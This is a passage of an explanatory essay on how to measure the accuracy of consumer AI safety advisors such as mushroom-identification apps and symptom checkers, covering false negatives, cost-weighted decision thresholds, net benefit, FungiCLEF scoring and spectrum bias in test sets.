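# Evaluating consumer AI advisors when a false negative can kill

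## What a false negative is when an app gives safety advice

Consumer AI advisors are apps and chatbots that tell people whether something is dangerous. A user might photograph a wild mushroom and ask whether it is edible, photograph a mole and ask whether it is dangerous, or describe chest pain and ask whether it can wait until Monday. The tool may raise a false alarm, which usually leads to a discarded meal or an unnecessary clinic visit, or it may call a real danger safe, in which case the user may die. Medical diagnostic tests make the same two kinds of error, and the standard medical terms for counting them also apply to consumer tools, with some adjustments.

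### The tools and the missing professional

Mushroom and plant identification apps work from photographs and usually infer toxicity from the species they identify. *Automatic Fungi Recognition* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2022) lists three mushroom apps that had each passed a million downloads by October 2021. *极其不靠谱！用AI技术识别蘑菇是否有毒风险很高* (张, 2026), a report from the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, cites experts who say the software finds the labelled photographs that most resemble the user's picture, then looks up whether that species is poisonous. In July 2026, a family of three in Guizhou province cooked wild mushrooms that an AI tool had labelled "non-toxic", and all three were poisoned.

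Skin-lesion apps take a photograph of a mole and return a risk level, or advice to see a doctor. Symptom checkers ask a series of questions and return possible causes, a degree of urgency, or both. General chatbots will attempt all of these jobs, and far more people use them. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) put the number who bring health questions to ChatGPT at more than 300 million a week. About seven in ten of its health conversations take place outside normal clinic hours, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026). (Clinic hours cover only nine hours of the day, so a majority outside them is no great surprise, but it does mean that the doctor's office is often shut when the question comes up.)

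Unlike with a clinical test, no professional reviews the results of these tools before the user acts on them. A laboratory result goes to a clinician who knows the patient's history, can order a second test and can decide not to believe the first. A forager with a phone app decides alone whether to eat what they have picked. American law gives this difference considerable weight. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains which decision-support software is not regulated as a medical device. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional and explain the basis of its advice well enough that the professional need not rely primarily on it. Software that advises patients does not qualify, although the FDA chooses not to enforce its rules against some functions whose risks it judges acceptable. Software that analyses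 medical images, including dermatology photographs, does not qualify either, whoever reads the result. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Direct-to-consumer Medical Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence Applications*, argued more generally that regulators should treat tools for personal use differently from tools for clinicians.

Makers often answer that their products only provide information. OpenAI states that ChatGPT does not replace medical professionals, and Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* notes that the company marketed its health product as neither a diagnostic nor a symptom-screening tool. Such statements matter for evaluation because under *STARD 2015*, a reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy, authors should state a test's intended use so that readers can interpret the accuracy figures. But a consumer tool's stated use can differ from its actual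 use. Fierce Healthcare's *40M people use ChatGPT to get answers to healthcare questions, OpenAI says* reports an OpenAI survey in which 55% of US adults who had recently used AI for their health had used it to check or explore symptoms. An evaluation based only on the disclaimer would leave out what most of those people were doing.

### The two-by-two table

To judge a diagnostic test, researchers apply it to cases whose true state they know from a more reliable source, and sort the results into four categories. A "positive" result means the tool has labeled the case "dangerous" or "emergency", so it is bad news.

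Suppose people photograph 1,000 mushrooms, 50 of them dangerous, and the app correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous ones and 90% of the safe ones.

| | Truly dangerous | Truly safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool says "dangerous" (positive) | 45 hits | 95 false positives (false alarms) | 140 |
| Tool says "safe" (negative) | 5 false negatives (misses) | 855 correct "safe" verdicts | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

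The usual measures are all ratios of these counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of dangerous cases among all cases | 50 / 1,000 = 5% |
| Sensitivity | Share of truly dangerous cases that the tool flags | 45 / 50 = 90% |
| Specificity | Share of truly safe cases that the tool calls safe | 855 / 950 = 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of "dangerous" verdicts that are right | 45 / 140 = 32% |
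| Negative predictive value | Share of "safe" verdicts that are right | 855 / 860 = 99.4% |
| Accuracy | Share of all verdicts that are right | 900 / 1,000 = 90% |

Sensitivity and specificity measure how often the app is right about mushrooms that are in fact dangerous or safe. The predictive values measure how often its verdicts are right, which is more useful to someone who has only the verdict. Here, 5 in 860 "safe" verdicts are wrong, or 1 in 172. Whether that error rate is tolerable depends on the consequences of an error. A forager who eats mushrooms on the strength of 30 "safe" verdicts in a season has about a 16% chance of eating at least one dangerous mushroom, if the errors are independent.

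Accuracy, the figure that advertisements tend to quote, is close to useless for judging safety advice. An app that ignores the photograph and always answers "safe" would be right about all 950 safe mushrooms and miss every dangerous one. Its accuracy would be 95%, higher than that of the app in the table. Accuracy counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, so it doesn't reflect how many times worse a miss is.

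The predictive values also move with prevalence, even when the tool stays exactly as it was. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* makes the standard distinction: statisticians generally treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, whereas predictive values change with how common the condition is. (The stability is itself an approximation, which fails when the test cases differ in kind from those met in use, a fault that goes by the name of spectrum bias.) Writing *p* for prevalence, *Se* for sensitivity and *Sp* for specificity, the share of "safe" verdicts that are wrong is

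$$\frac{(1-Se)\,p}{(1-Se)\,p + Sp\,(1-p)}$$

With *p* at 5% and the other two at 90%, this gives 0.005 / 0.860, the same 1 in 172.

### What counts as dangerous, and who decides

Sorting cases into the columns of the table requires a reference standard, the best available way of establishing the truth. Older texts called this the gold standard, but *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* explains that writers came to prefer "reference standard" because they doubted that some of these standards were good enough to be called gold. For a mole, the reference standard is a biopsy. For a mushroom, it is usually an expert's identification, though *FungiTastic* (Picek, Janoušková and colleagues, 2024), a collection of about 350,000 fungus observations for testing image software, includes a test set of 2,041 observations with labels from DNA sequencing. A mistake in the reference standard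 puts a case in the wrong column, which gives the tool undeserved blame or credit.

Even when an app identifies a mushroom correctly, someone must still decide which species count as dangerous. *Mushroom Poisoning* (Keller, Klukowska-Rötzler et al., 2018), a study of emergency patients in Bern, cites an estimate that 5,000 mushroom species exist. Of these, 200 to 300 are established as safe to eat and 50 to 100 are known to be poisonous, and nobody has investigated the toxicity of most of the rest. Sorting species into edible and poisonous leaves no category for those whose toxicity is unknown. FungiTastic cautiously labels every non-edible species poisonous, on the ground that such species can also cause serious illness.

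The definition of "dangerous" greatly affects how often a "safe" verdict is wrong. Keller and colleagues also report on voluntary checkpoints in French-speaking Switzerland, where foragers can have their baskets inspected. Of 4,504 harvests in 2014, 37.9% contained inedible species, 12.5% poisonous ones and 1.7% lethal ones. With sensitivity and specificity held at 90%, the formula gives about 1 wrong verdict in every 520 "safe" ones if only lethal species count as dangerous, 1 in 64 if poisonous species do, and about 1 in 16 if inedible ones do. The calculation is rough, since a harvest is a whole basket and no real tool would have the same sensitivity under all three definitions. But a miss rate for a mushroom app is incomplete without the definition of "dangerous" behind it, which can change the answer thirtyfold.

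Edible mushrooms can still make people ill. Most of the 51 patients in the Bern study had eaten edible species, and poor handling probably made them ill, such as carrying the mushrooms in plastic bags or storing the cooked dish too long. An app that had identified those mushrooms correctly and called them safe would score a correct negative in the table, even though they made people ill.

### Naming the species and judging the danger

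An app that gives safety advice produces a false negative only when it calls a dangerous item safe. Most photo identification tools produce a name, and most tests of them count wrong names, but naming an item is a different task from judging whether it is dangerous. If the app mistakes one edible mushroom species for another, the user can still eat it safely. If it mistakes one deadly species for another, the user still gets a warning, though the exact species may matter later to a doctor. Mistaking an edible mushroom for a deadly one is a false alarm.

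The confusions that matter are therefore between edible species and their dangerous look-alikes. One mycologist in 张's report gives the example of a deadly white *Amanita* and the white termite mushroom, which is prized as food. The *Amanita* has a ring round the stem and a cup at its base. The termite mushroom has no ring, and its long, root-like stalk runs down into a termite nest. Much of this evidence is at or below ground level, so a snapshot from above doesn't show it.

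FungiCLEF, an annual competition in recognising fungi from photographs, has scored species identification separately from telling poisonous fungi from edible ones. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2023*, by Picek, Šulc and colleagues, reports that the winning team's software got the species wrong in 24.9% of observations but called only 5.31% of the poisonous specimens edible and 2.05% of the edible ones poisonous. (One sentence of the overview puts the share of poisonous specimens called edible at 2–2.5%, but its chart and its statement of the winner's results both give 5.31%.) Most of the naming errors therefore did not put a specimen in the wrong category. In the table's terms, the software had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 98%.

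The ranking of tools can also change depending on which errors are counted. *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, by Picek, Šulc and Matas, reports one score for naming errors and another for confusing poisonous and edible species, in which calling a poisonous species edible added 100 points and the reverse added 1. The team with the best danger score, an average of 0.072 points per observation, came fifth at naming, with 37.7% of names wrong. The team that came second at naming, with 26.9% wrong, had a danger score of 0.396, more than five times as high. Teams could enter different software for each score, so these comparisons are between teams and not strictly between single models. The overall winner had added a rule that blocked the prediction of an edible species whenever there was a significant chance that the specimen was poisonous. Such a rule will sometimes replace a correct name with a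 wrong one, but foragers are better off with it. These systems belong to an earlier generation of image software, so their error rates are no guide to current products, but naming species and avoiding dangerous confusions are separate tasks in any generation.

Overall accuracy at naming species does not measure sensitivity. The recognition system that Picek and colleagues built for the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a citizen-science project, ranked the right species first in 69.28% of records, and users choosing among its suggestions reached 92.82%. Neither figure shows how many of the remaining errors were poisonous mushrooms identified as edible species.

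The Danish app is also hard to place in the table because it gives no verdict. It shows the ten most likely species, always with a warning not to rely on them to decide what is edible, and hides its probability scores because a high one could mislead someone into eating a toxic mushroom. If the first species listed is edible and the fourth is deadly, it is unclear whether the answer counts as "safe". The same problem arises when a chatbot calls a mushroom probably edible and recommends consulting an expert. A tester has to decide how to classify such answers before looking at the results, and decide separately how to treat abstentions, where the tool declines to give a verdict.

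### Triage levels

Symptom checkers and chatbots usually respond to a reported pain by recommending a level of urgency rather than calling it "dangerous" or "safe". They may advise the user to call an ambulance, see a doctor today, see one this week, or look after themselves at home. This sorting is called triage. Advice that is less urgent than the case needs is under-triage, and advice that is more urgent is over-triage.

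To get back to the two-by-two table, the tester draws a line across the levels of advice and counts everything above it as positive. Suppose 100 people with a true emergency consult a symptom checker, which sends 80 to the emergency department, tells 15 to see a doctor the same day and tells 5 to rest at home. If only "go to the emergency department" counts as an alarm, there are 20 misses and the sensitivity is 80%. If any advice to see a doctor that day counts, there are 5 misses and the sensitivity is 95%. Both figures are valid, but for a heart attack it makes more sense to count only "go to the emergency department", since a doctor's appointment later that day may be too late.

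Not every under-triage is a false negative in this sense. If a tool tells someone with a rash to stay at home when they should see a doctor that week, the advice is too relaxed, but the person didn't need emergency care. Studies that report a single under-triage rate combine such cases with missed emergencies that can kill.

### Why a miss can be fatal

The death cap, *Amanita phalloides*, shows how much harm a wrong answer of "safe" can do before anyone notices. Its poisons, the amatoxins, attack the liver and kidneys. *Amatoxin Intoxication and Wild Mushroom Poisoning* (Dimitrova, Cherneva and colleagues, 2026) describes the illness in four stages. The first has no symptoms and lasts eight to ten hours on average, or 24 to 36 in rare cases, long enough that patients often fail to connect the later illness with the mushrooms. The second brings up to two days of vomiting and watery diarrhoea,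 and a doctor who does not hear about the meal may take this for ordinary gastroenteritis and send the patient home. In the third, the stomach symptoms fade and the patient seems to recover, while the damage to the liver and kidneys continues. In the fourth, several organs fail, typically two to six days after the meal according to Keller and colleagues, who cite death rates of up to 15–30% for mushrooms containing amatoxin.

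Feeling well at bedtime therefore seems to confirm that the app was right. The false verdict also removes the user's reason to seek help during the hours without symptoms, even though treatment is time-sensitive. Doctors give activated charcoal to bind poison still in the gut, and silibinin, a milk thistle extract, to hinder liver cells from taking up the toxin. Early vomiting usually points to a milder poisoning, but it is not a reliable sign. One of the three confirmed death cap patients in Bern fell ill in under six hours. Another had normal laboratory results for three days, went into kidney failure on the fourth, and left hospital after 33 days.

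## How unequal error costs change which tool is best

Because a miss can kill while a false alarm about a mushroom usually wastes only a meal, a tool should warn even when the probability of danger is well below 50%. The right threshold depends on the cost ratio, which is how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. This ratio also determines which of two imperfect tools does less harm.

### The decision threshold

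Suppose a tool puts the probability that a mushroom is dangerous at *p*. Let $C_{FP}$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_{FN}$ the cost of a miss, each compared with the right verdict on the same mushroom. A warning is wrong only if the mushroom is safe, so its expected cost is $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. A verdict of "safe" is wrong only if the mushroom is dangerous, so its expected cost is $p\,C_{FN}$. Warning is cheaper when $p\,C_{FN} > (1-p)\,C_{FP}$, which rearranges to

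$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1+R}$$

where *R* is the cost ratio. The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of danger above which the tool should warn. If a miss is 19 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 5%, an example that *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* works through for medical treatment. If it is 100 times worse, the threshold is just under 1%. A tool that simply reports the likelier of "safe" and "dangerous" has a threshold of 50%, which amounts to treating a poisoning as no worse than a wasted meal, whether or not anyone intended that.

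The idea entered medicine through Pauker and Kassirer, who asked when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give their answer as

$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

where *B* is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and *H* is the net harm of treating someone who does not. With a warning in place of a treatment, *B*/*H* is the cost ratio. It follows that the cost of a miss is only the harm that a warning would have prevented. If nothing can be done about a disease, missing it costs little in this calculation, however terrible the disease. For a mushroom still in the basket, a warning that the user heeds prevents all of the harm.

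In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer extended the rule to doctors who can also order a test. They derived one probability of disease at which testing becomes worthwhile and a higher one at which the doctor should treat without testing. A test helps only if its result can move the probability of disease across the treatment threshold. In an example from the National Academies Press, the probability of disease is 98% after an abnormal exercise test and 76% after a normal one, so a doctor who would treat at either probability has no use for the test.

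Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same harm twice, once in the probability and again in the costs. If a mushroom app's cost ratio already reflects that only some people who eat a poisonous species become gravely ill, *p* has to be the probability that the species is poisonous. Using the probability of grave illness would discount the danger twice, and the app would warn too rarely.

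### Three tools and 1,000 mushrooms

Three tools classify the same 1,000 mushrooms as before, 50 of which are dangerous. Tool A is the app from the earlier example, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Tool B has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 60%. It could be the same software as A with a lower threshold for answering "dangerous". The third tool ignores the photograph and always answers "dangerous". A false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs *R*.

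| | Misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool A | 5 | 95 | 90% | 5*R* + 95 |
| Tool B | 0.5 | 380 | 62% | 0.5*R* + 380 |
| Always "dangerous" | 0 | 950 | 5% | 950 |

(Half a miss is an average: tool B misses one dangerous mushroom in every 2,000 mushrooms that people show it.)

A and B have the same total cost when 4.5*R* = 285, so A is the better of the two up to a cost ratio of about 63. Between 63 and 1,140, B has the lowest total, even though its users throw away four in ten of their good mushrooms. Above 1,140, throwing everything away has the lowest total. At a ratio of 100, the totals are 595 for A, 430 for B and 950 for throwing everything away. At 1,000, they are 5,095, 880 and 950, so A is by far the most harmful option despite being the most accurate tool.

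These limits follow from how often a "safe" verdict is wrong. For B, 1 in 1,141 "safe" verdicts is wrong. If a miss is more than 1,140 times as bad as a false alarm, the risk remaining after a "safe" verdict from B still exceeds the decision threshold, and the user should discard the mushroom. For A, 1 in 172 "safe" verdicts is wrong, so the limit is a ratio of 171. Above that ratio, A is as useless as the exercise test, because the user should discard the mushroom whichever verdict A gives.

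The crossing points also move with prevalence. For any two tools where one has the higher specificity and the other the higher sensitivity, the costs are equal at

$$R = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{Sp_A - Sp_B}{Se_B - Se_A}$$

where π is the prevalence. If only 1.7% of the mushrooms were dangerous, the share of Swiss harvests in which inspectors found lethal species, A would remain the better tool up to a ratio of about 193. When danger is rarer, B's extra sensitivity prevents fewer poisonings while its false alarms stay about as common. Someone choosing between the tools therefore needs the prevalence as well as the cost ratio.

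### Why the usual scores miss the difference

Because accuracy weighs both errors equally, it fixes the cost ratio at 1. The F1 score, popular in machine learning, looks more sophisticated. It is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and it works out as

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where *TP*, *FP* and *FN* are the numbers of true alarms, false alarms and misses. It ignores correct "safe" verdicts, so a tool can't raise its score by calling common safe species safe. But misses and false alarms still enter the formula with the same weight. Tool A scores 0.47, tool B 0.21 and the constant warning 0.10.

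The area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve suits tools that give a probability. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it is the chance that a random dangerous case gets a higher probability than a random safe one. For a tool that only labels cases dangerous or safe, the area equals the average of sensitivity and specificity: 0.90 for A, 0.795 for B and 0.5 for the constant warning. So all three scores put the tools in the same order, however harmful a miss is.

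Another weakness of the area is that it depends only on how a tool ranks cases. An app that halved all its probabilities would keep the same area, but at a fixed threshold it would miss more dangerous mushrooms. In *Decision curve analysis* (2023), the statistician Andrew Vickers describes two models for predicting whether a biopsy will find prostate cancer. One had the larger area, 0.67 against 0.61, but its probabilities were somewhat inaccurate, and a doctor could not tell from those two facts which model to use.

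Researchers who build mushroom classifiers know that some errors are worse than others. *Danish Fungi 2020* (2021), which introduced the photographs used in the first FungiCLEF competitions, notes that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one is the more serious problem. The paper measures accuracy and an F1 score averaged over species, so that rare species count as much as common ones. It points out that F1 makes it easy to assign a cost to each type of error, but the formula it uses doesn't include those costs.

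In *Attention-Enhanced Multi-Scale Feature-Wise Linear Modulation...*, He, Lv and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that labels mushrooms poisonous or edible. Its headline figures are an accuracy of 95.58% and an F1 score of 0.9455. That accuracy means about 52 errors on their 1,171 validation photographs. Depending on how many of those errors were misses rather than false alarms, the software could have called anywhere from 0% to 11% of the poisonous mushrooms edible. The researchers include the false-negative rate among their measures and call a miss the more critical error, but their training procedure penalised both errors by the same formula, and their abstract omits the false-negative rate.

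### Net benefit and decision curves

Vickers and Elkin proposed a score in 2006 that takes the cost ratio into account. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains its use. The score, called net benefit, counts true alarms and subtracts false alarms after scaling them down:

$$\text{Net benefit} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here *n* is the number of cases and $p_t$ is the decision threshold. At a threshold of 1%, the last fraction is 1/99, so 99 false alarms cancel out one true alarm. For tool B this gives 0.0495 − 0.380/99, or about 0.0457. B is therefore worth as much as a tool that caught 45.7 dangerous mushrooms per 1,000 and never raised a false alarm. On the same scale A scores 0.0440, the constant warning 0.0404, and a tool that always says "safe" zero. (Net benefit is the total cost from the table in another form, namely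 the prevalence minus the total cost divided by *nR*, so it always ranks tools in the same order.)

*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the formula for weighing false alarms against true ones to the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Peirce. Vickers and Elkin contributed the decision curve, which plots the result over a range of thresholds, next to the results of treating everyone and treating no one. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) count it as a major advantage that the method needs no outside data on costs and preferences. Readers can find their own threshold on the horizontal axis and see which line is highest there.

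For the mushroom tools, always warning is best below a threshold of about 0.09%, B is best from there to 1.6%, and A is best from there to 32%. Above 32%, where a miss is at most about twice as bad as a false alarm, eating everything is better than using A. B's net benefit is negative above 11.5%, so someone who considers a miss only five times as bad as a false alarm would do better to eat everything than to follow B. Few foragers would have so low a ratio for lethal species, but some might for a species that causes an hour of nausea.

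Analysts still have to decide which part of the curve matters. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education*, a 2026 study of software that classifies breast cell samples, used thresholds from 5% to 30%, chosen in advance, for referring a sample to an expert. These thresholds correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to about 2.3. The plot extends to 95% so that readers can see how the result depends on the chosen range.

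Critics have found several weaknesses in the method. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* notes that the profit from a true alarm and the loss from a false one are usually unknown and can't be measured. Comparing tools over a range of thresholds avoids this problem if one tool is best throughout the range. It doesn't settle the choice between A and B, because their lines cross at 1.6% and reasonable people could choose a threshold on either side.

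Rousson and Zumbrunn, in *Decision curve analysis revisited* (2011), objected that net benefit depends on which outcome the analyst codes as positive. At a threshold of 1%, B beats A by the equivalent of only 1.6 extra true alarms per 1,000 mushrooms. If the analyst instead counts correct "safe" verdicts and subtracts 99 for each miss, B's lead is about 160 per 1,000. B wins either way and the underlying difference is the same, so the coding affects only how large B's advantage looks.

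A more recent paper, Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*, criticizes Pauker and Kassirer's original threshold model for treating a test's sensitivity and specificity as fixed. Many tests produce a number, and the best cutoff depends on how probable the disease was before the test. Ignoring this makes tests look less useful than they are. Likewise, an app that gives only A's verdicts is useless at a cost ratio of 200, but the same software is useful if it can be run with B's threshold.

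### FungiCLEF's hundredfold penalty

In 2023, the FungiCLEF competition introduced a penalty of 100 points for calling a poisonous species edible and 1 point for calling an edible species poisonous. Confusing two poisonous species or two edible ones added nothing to this penalty. By the formula above, the matching decision threshold is 1/101, or 0.99%. A combined score added the penalty points to the 1 point given for each wrong species name.

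In 2023 the penalty did not change the winner, because one team came first on every score that Picek and colleagues reported. It did reverse the order of the next two teams. The team that came second at naming got 38% of names wrong, compared with 41.7% for the team behind it. But its danger score was worse, at 0.268 compared with 0.194, and it fell to third on the combined score. The organisers remarked that no team had tuned its software for all of the cost functions.

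Several teams did so in 2024, when the combined score decided the official ranking. According to Picek and colleagues, one team came first at naming, another at avoiding dangerous confusions and a third on the combined score. The overall winner came fourth at naming.

Wolf, Thelen and Beyerer, in *Poison-Aware Open-Set Fungi Classification*, explain the winner's rule for blocking risky "edible" verdicts. Their software first ranked the species by probability. If the probability of the leading poisonous species reached a set fraction of that of the leading species overall, the software moved the poisonous one to the top. In their validation tests, a fraction of one tenth cut the danger score from 0.181 to 0.076, while the share of wrong names rose only from 41.0% to 41.6%. Lowering the bar to a twentieth made both scores slightly worse, because the additional false alarms outweighed the poisonings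 avoided, even at 1 point against 100. The competition entry used one thirteenth, which had done best on the public test set. (The rule compares two single species and not the total probability of poison with the total probability of safety, so its best setting need not be a hundredth.)

Tan, Li and colleagues (2024), who had the best danger score, came closer to the textbook rule. In *Say No to the Poisonous Fungi*, they merged all 49 poisonous species into one class so that the software could judge whether a mushroom was poisonous before identifying its species. It answered "poisonous" whenever the probability of that class exceeded 1%, almost exactly the threshold that a ratio of 100 implies. On the validation photographs, lowering the threshold from 20% to 1% reduced the danger score from 0.258 to 0.123. The published comparison includes no threshold below 1%, so it doesn't show where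 the improvement would have stopped.

A tool that gets more names right can still make more dangerous mistakes. In *Fine-Grained Classification for Poisonous Fungi Identification with Transfer Learning*, Chiu, Heil and colleagues (2024) averaged the outputs of two models and got 78.0% of names right, more than any of the single models they list. But the combination had a danger score of 0.385 (lower is safer), while three of the single models scored between 0.28 and 0.32 and got 72% to 75% of names right. A developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the combination, though any of those three would have been safer for foragers.

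The latest edition of FungiCLEF dropped the penalty and ranked teams by top-5 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right species was among the software's five suggestions. Janouskova, Matas and Picek (2025), in *Overview of FungiCLEF 2025*, report that 74 teams tried to identify rare species from at most four training observations per species. The top three teams scored 78.9%, 78.1% and 76.6%, and second and third places would have changed under other measures of accuracy. Top-5 accuracy makes sense for an expert who wants candidates to check, but it is a poor measure for a forager, because a list with an edible species first and the true, deadly one fifth counts as a success.

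LifeCLEF, the programme that includes FungiCLEF, ran five challenges in 2026, none on fungi. Developers can still test their software with unequal costs on FungiTastic's *Cost-sensitive Classification* benchmark, which lets them set their own cost for each kind of error.

### How heavy the penalty should be

The FungiCLEF overviews state the weight of 100 without deriving it. A rough calculation suggests the weight is reasonable for mild poisons and far too low for deadly ones. Suppose a discarded meal is worth €10. A ratio of 100 then puts the cost of a poisoning at €1,000, which seems fair for a night of vomiting. If the mushroom is a death cap and kills 15% of those who eat it, the same ratio values a life at less than €7,000. Valuing a life at even €1 million would raise the ratio to 15,000. If all 50 dangerous mushrooms in the example were that deadly, a tool with B's specificity would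 need a sensitivity above 99.92% to do better than a constant warning. A single weight cannot fit both mild and deadly poisons, so a careful evaluation would weight lethal species separately.

An infinite cost ratio can't help anyone choose between tools. If no number of wasted meals is worth a life, the decision threshold is zero. Any tool that ever misses a poisonous mushroom then ranks below the constant warning, and a tool with one miss in a million ranks no better than one that misses half of all death caps. People who eat wild mushrooms don't apply this standard themselves, since even an expert's identification carries some risk. The cost table is also accurate only if users obey the constant warning, but an app that calls every mushroom poisonous gives them no reason to. Those who go back to their own judgement will miss some poisonous mushrooms.

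False alarms can also do more harm than the mushroom example suggests. In Pauker and Kassirer's model, *H* was the harm of treating a healthy person, which can be serious. Djulbegovic and colleagues work through the case of anticoagulants, which prevent dangerous clots but can cause major or even fatal bleeding. A false alarm about a mole can lead to a biopsy and a scar. A false alarm about chest pain takes up a place in an emergency department that someone else may need. Needless calls have also surged at French poison centres. A ratio that suits mushrooms would therefore be wrong for chest pain, even if the two dangers were equally deadly.

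### Who sets the ratio

Rousson and Zumbrunn say that how people weigh false alarms against misses is typically subjective, and they expect it to vary between clinicians and between patients. Djulbegovic and colleagues account for differences between patients by multiplying the threshold by the relative value the patient places on the harms of treatment. A patient who minds bleeding twice as much as a clot has twice the threshold of one who minds them equally.

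One way to find someone's ratio is to ask how many needless interventions they would accept to catch one real case. Someone who would accept 19 has a threshold of 5%. A less direct way is to infer the threshold from their decisions on written cases. In a study that did this, American physicians would treat a suspected acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or the threat of one) at a probability of 76%, and Swiss physicians at 58%. The thresholds for ordering a test were far lower, at 3.8% and 0.7%, though chance could explain that difference between the countries. The cases about leg clots and urinary infections gave no clear results, perhaps because of their wording.

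The testing thresholds are more relevant to consumer tools, because an app that sends someone to hospital is in effect sending them for tests. If we treat them as warning thresholds, they correspond to cost ratios of about 25 and 140. This is only approximate, because a testing threshold also depends on the test's risks and accuracy. Even so, in the mushroom example, tool A would be better than tool B at the American figure, and tool B would be better at the Swiss one.

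Health services, developers and scientists may also weigh the two errors differently. When a person with chest pain goes to hospital for nothing, they lose an evening, but the health service pays for the examination and other patients wait longer. The service may therefore want a lower cost ratio than the patient does. A developer may lose customers through false alarms and face lawsuits over misses, but neither loss necessarily matches the harm to users. In 2023, another FungiCLEF score, meant for biologists collecting records, gave a penalty of 10 points for failing to notice an unfamiliar species and only 0.1 for mistaking a familiar species for an unfamiliar one, whether or not the mushroom was poisonous.

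The developer usually decides how to weigh missed dangers against false alarms, because the warning threshold is part of the software. A user can't tell from a verdict of "safe" whether the app warns at a 5% chance of danger or at 0.1%. Developers could publish sensitivity and specificity at several thresholds, which would let a health service or a cautious forager weigh the two errors differently. They could also let users choose the threshold, but a user who set it too high for a family meal would be choosing that risk for the whole family.

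## How the choice of test cases distorts measured accuracy

The comparison of tools A and B assumed that each tool's sensitivity and specificity were known, but a tester has to estimate them from a set of cases. The same tool can score 94% or 68% depending on which cases the tester chooses. The estimate is also less reliable if nobody checks the "safe" verdicts, if the tool was trained on the test photographs, or if the set contains too few dangerous cases. Most of these faults make a tool look safer than it is.

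### Spectrum bias

In 1978 Ransohoff and Feinstein warned that a diagnostic test can appear more accurate than it is when researchers try it on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people. They gave two examples of tests that seemed promising at first but later disappointed doctors: carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood protein that can indicate bowel cancer, and nitro-blue tetrazolium, a dye test for bacterial infection. The problem became known as spectrum bias. Severe disease is usually easier to detect than mild disease, so a group of very ill patients raises the measured sensitivity. A comparison group of healthy volunteers raises the measured specificity, because they don't have the other illnesses that might cause false positives.

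*Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (Lachs et al., 1992) measured how the mix of patients affects the measured accuracy of the dipstick test for urinary tract infections. The study covered 366 consecutive adults at a city emergency department and walk-in clinic whose doctors had ordered a urine test. Before the urine was tested, each doctor recorded the patient's symptoms and estimated the probability of an infection. Technologists in the same laboratory, who did not know these estimates, then ran the same dipstick test and a culture, the reference standard, for every patient. Among the 107 patients whose doctors had put the probability above 50%, the dipstick caught 92% of infections and missed 8%. Among the other 259, it caught 56% and missed 44%. The abstract gives a confidence interval of 3% to 79% for the 56% figure. The 3% looks like a misprint, but the estimate is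 imprecise either way.

The dipstick therefore did worst with the patients who had few typical symptoms, for whom doctors have the least other evidence. Consumer tools probably face the same difficulty, since people tend to consult them when unsure. A forager who recognises a fly agaric by its red cap and white spots has no reason to ask an app about it.

Many studies recruit one group known to be sick and another known to be healthy. *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a course chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, explains that because these studies don't start with people whose condition is unknown, they tend to include people whose true state is more clear-cut than it would be in a clinic. A tester who downloads 100 photographs of famous poisonous mushrooms and 100 of popular edible ones is using the same design.

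Methodologists have estimated the resulting inflation by comparing diagnostic odds ratios across studies with different designs. The diagnostic odds ratio is the odds of an alarm in a dangerous case divided by the odds of an alarm in a safe one. Tool A, with a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, has an odds ratio of 9 ÷ 1/9, or 81. Across 218 evaluations of medical tests, odds ratios were three times as high in studies with a separate control group as in studies of ordinary patients (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If tool A was tested with a separate control group and its odds ratio was inflated threefold, its true odds ratio would be 27. That corresponds to a sensitivity and specificity of about 84%, so the tool would miss about 16% of dangerous cases instead of 10%.

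A later comparison covering 487 studies estimated the inflation at a factor of 4.9 for designs that compared severe cases with healthy controls. But only five studies had that design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37, so those data alone don't rule out that the design makes no difference. The inflation was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol abuse, so no single correction factor will fit every tool.

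Test cases can also be too hard. In the same 487 studies, choosing patients whom a doctor had referred for the test roughly halved the odds ratio compared with choosing them by their symptoms, possibly because doctors treat the obvious cases without testing and refer the doubtful ones. A mushroom test made up entirely of deadly look-alikes would likewise understate how often an app is right in ordinary use.

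### A worked example with look-alikes

Suppose an app catches 98% of distinctive poisonous species and 60% of look-alikes. If *w* is the share of look-alikes among the dangerous test items, its sensitivity is

$$Se = 0.98\,(1-w) + 0.60\,w$$

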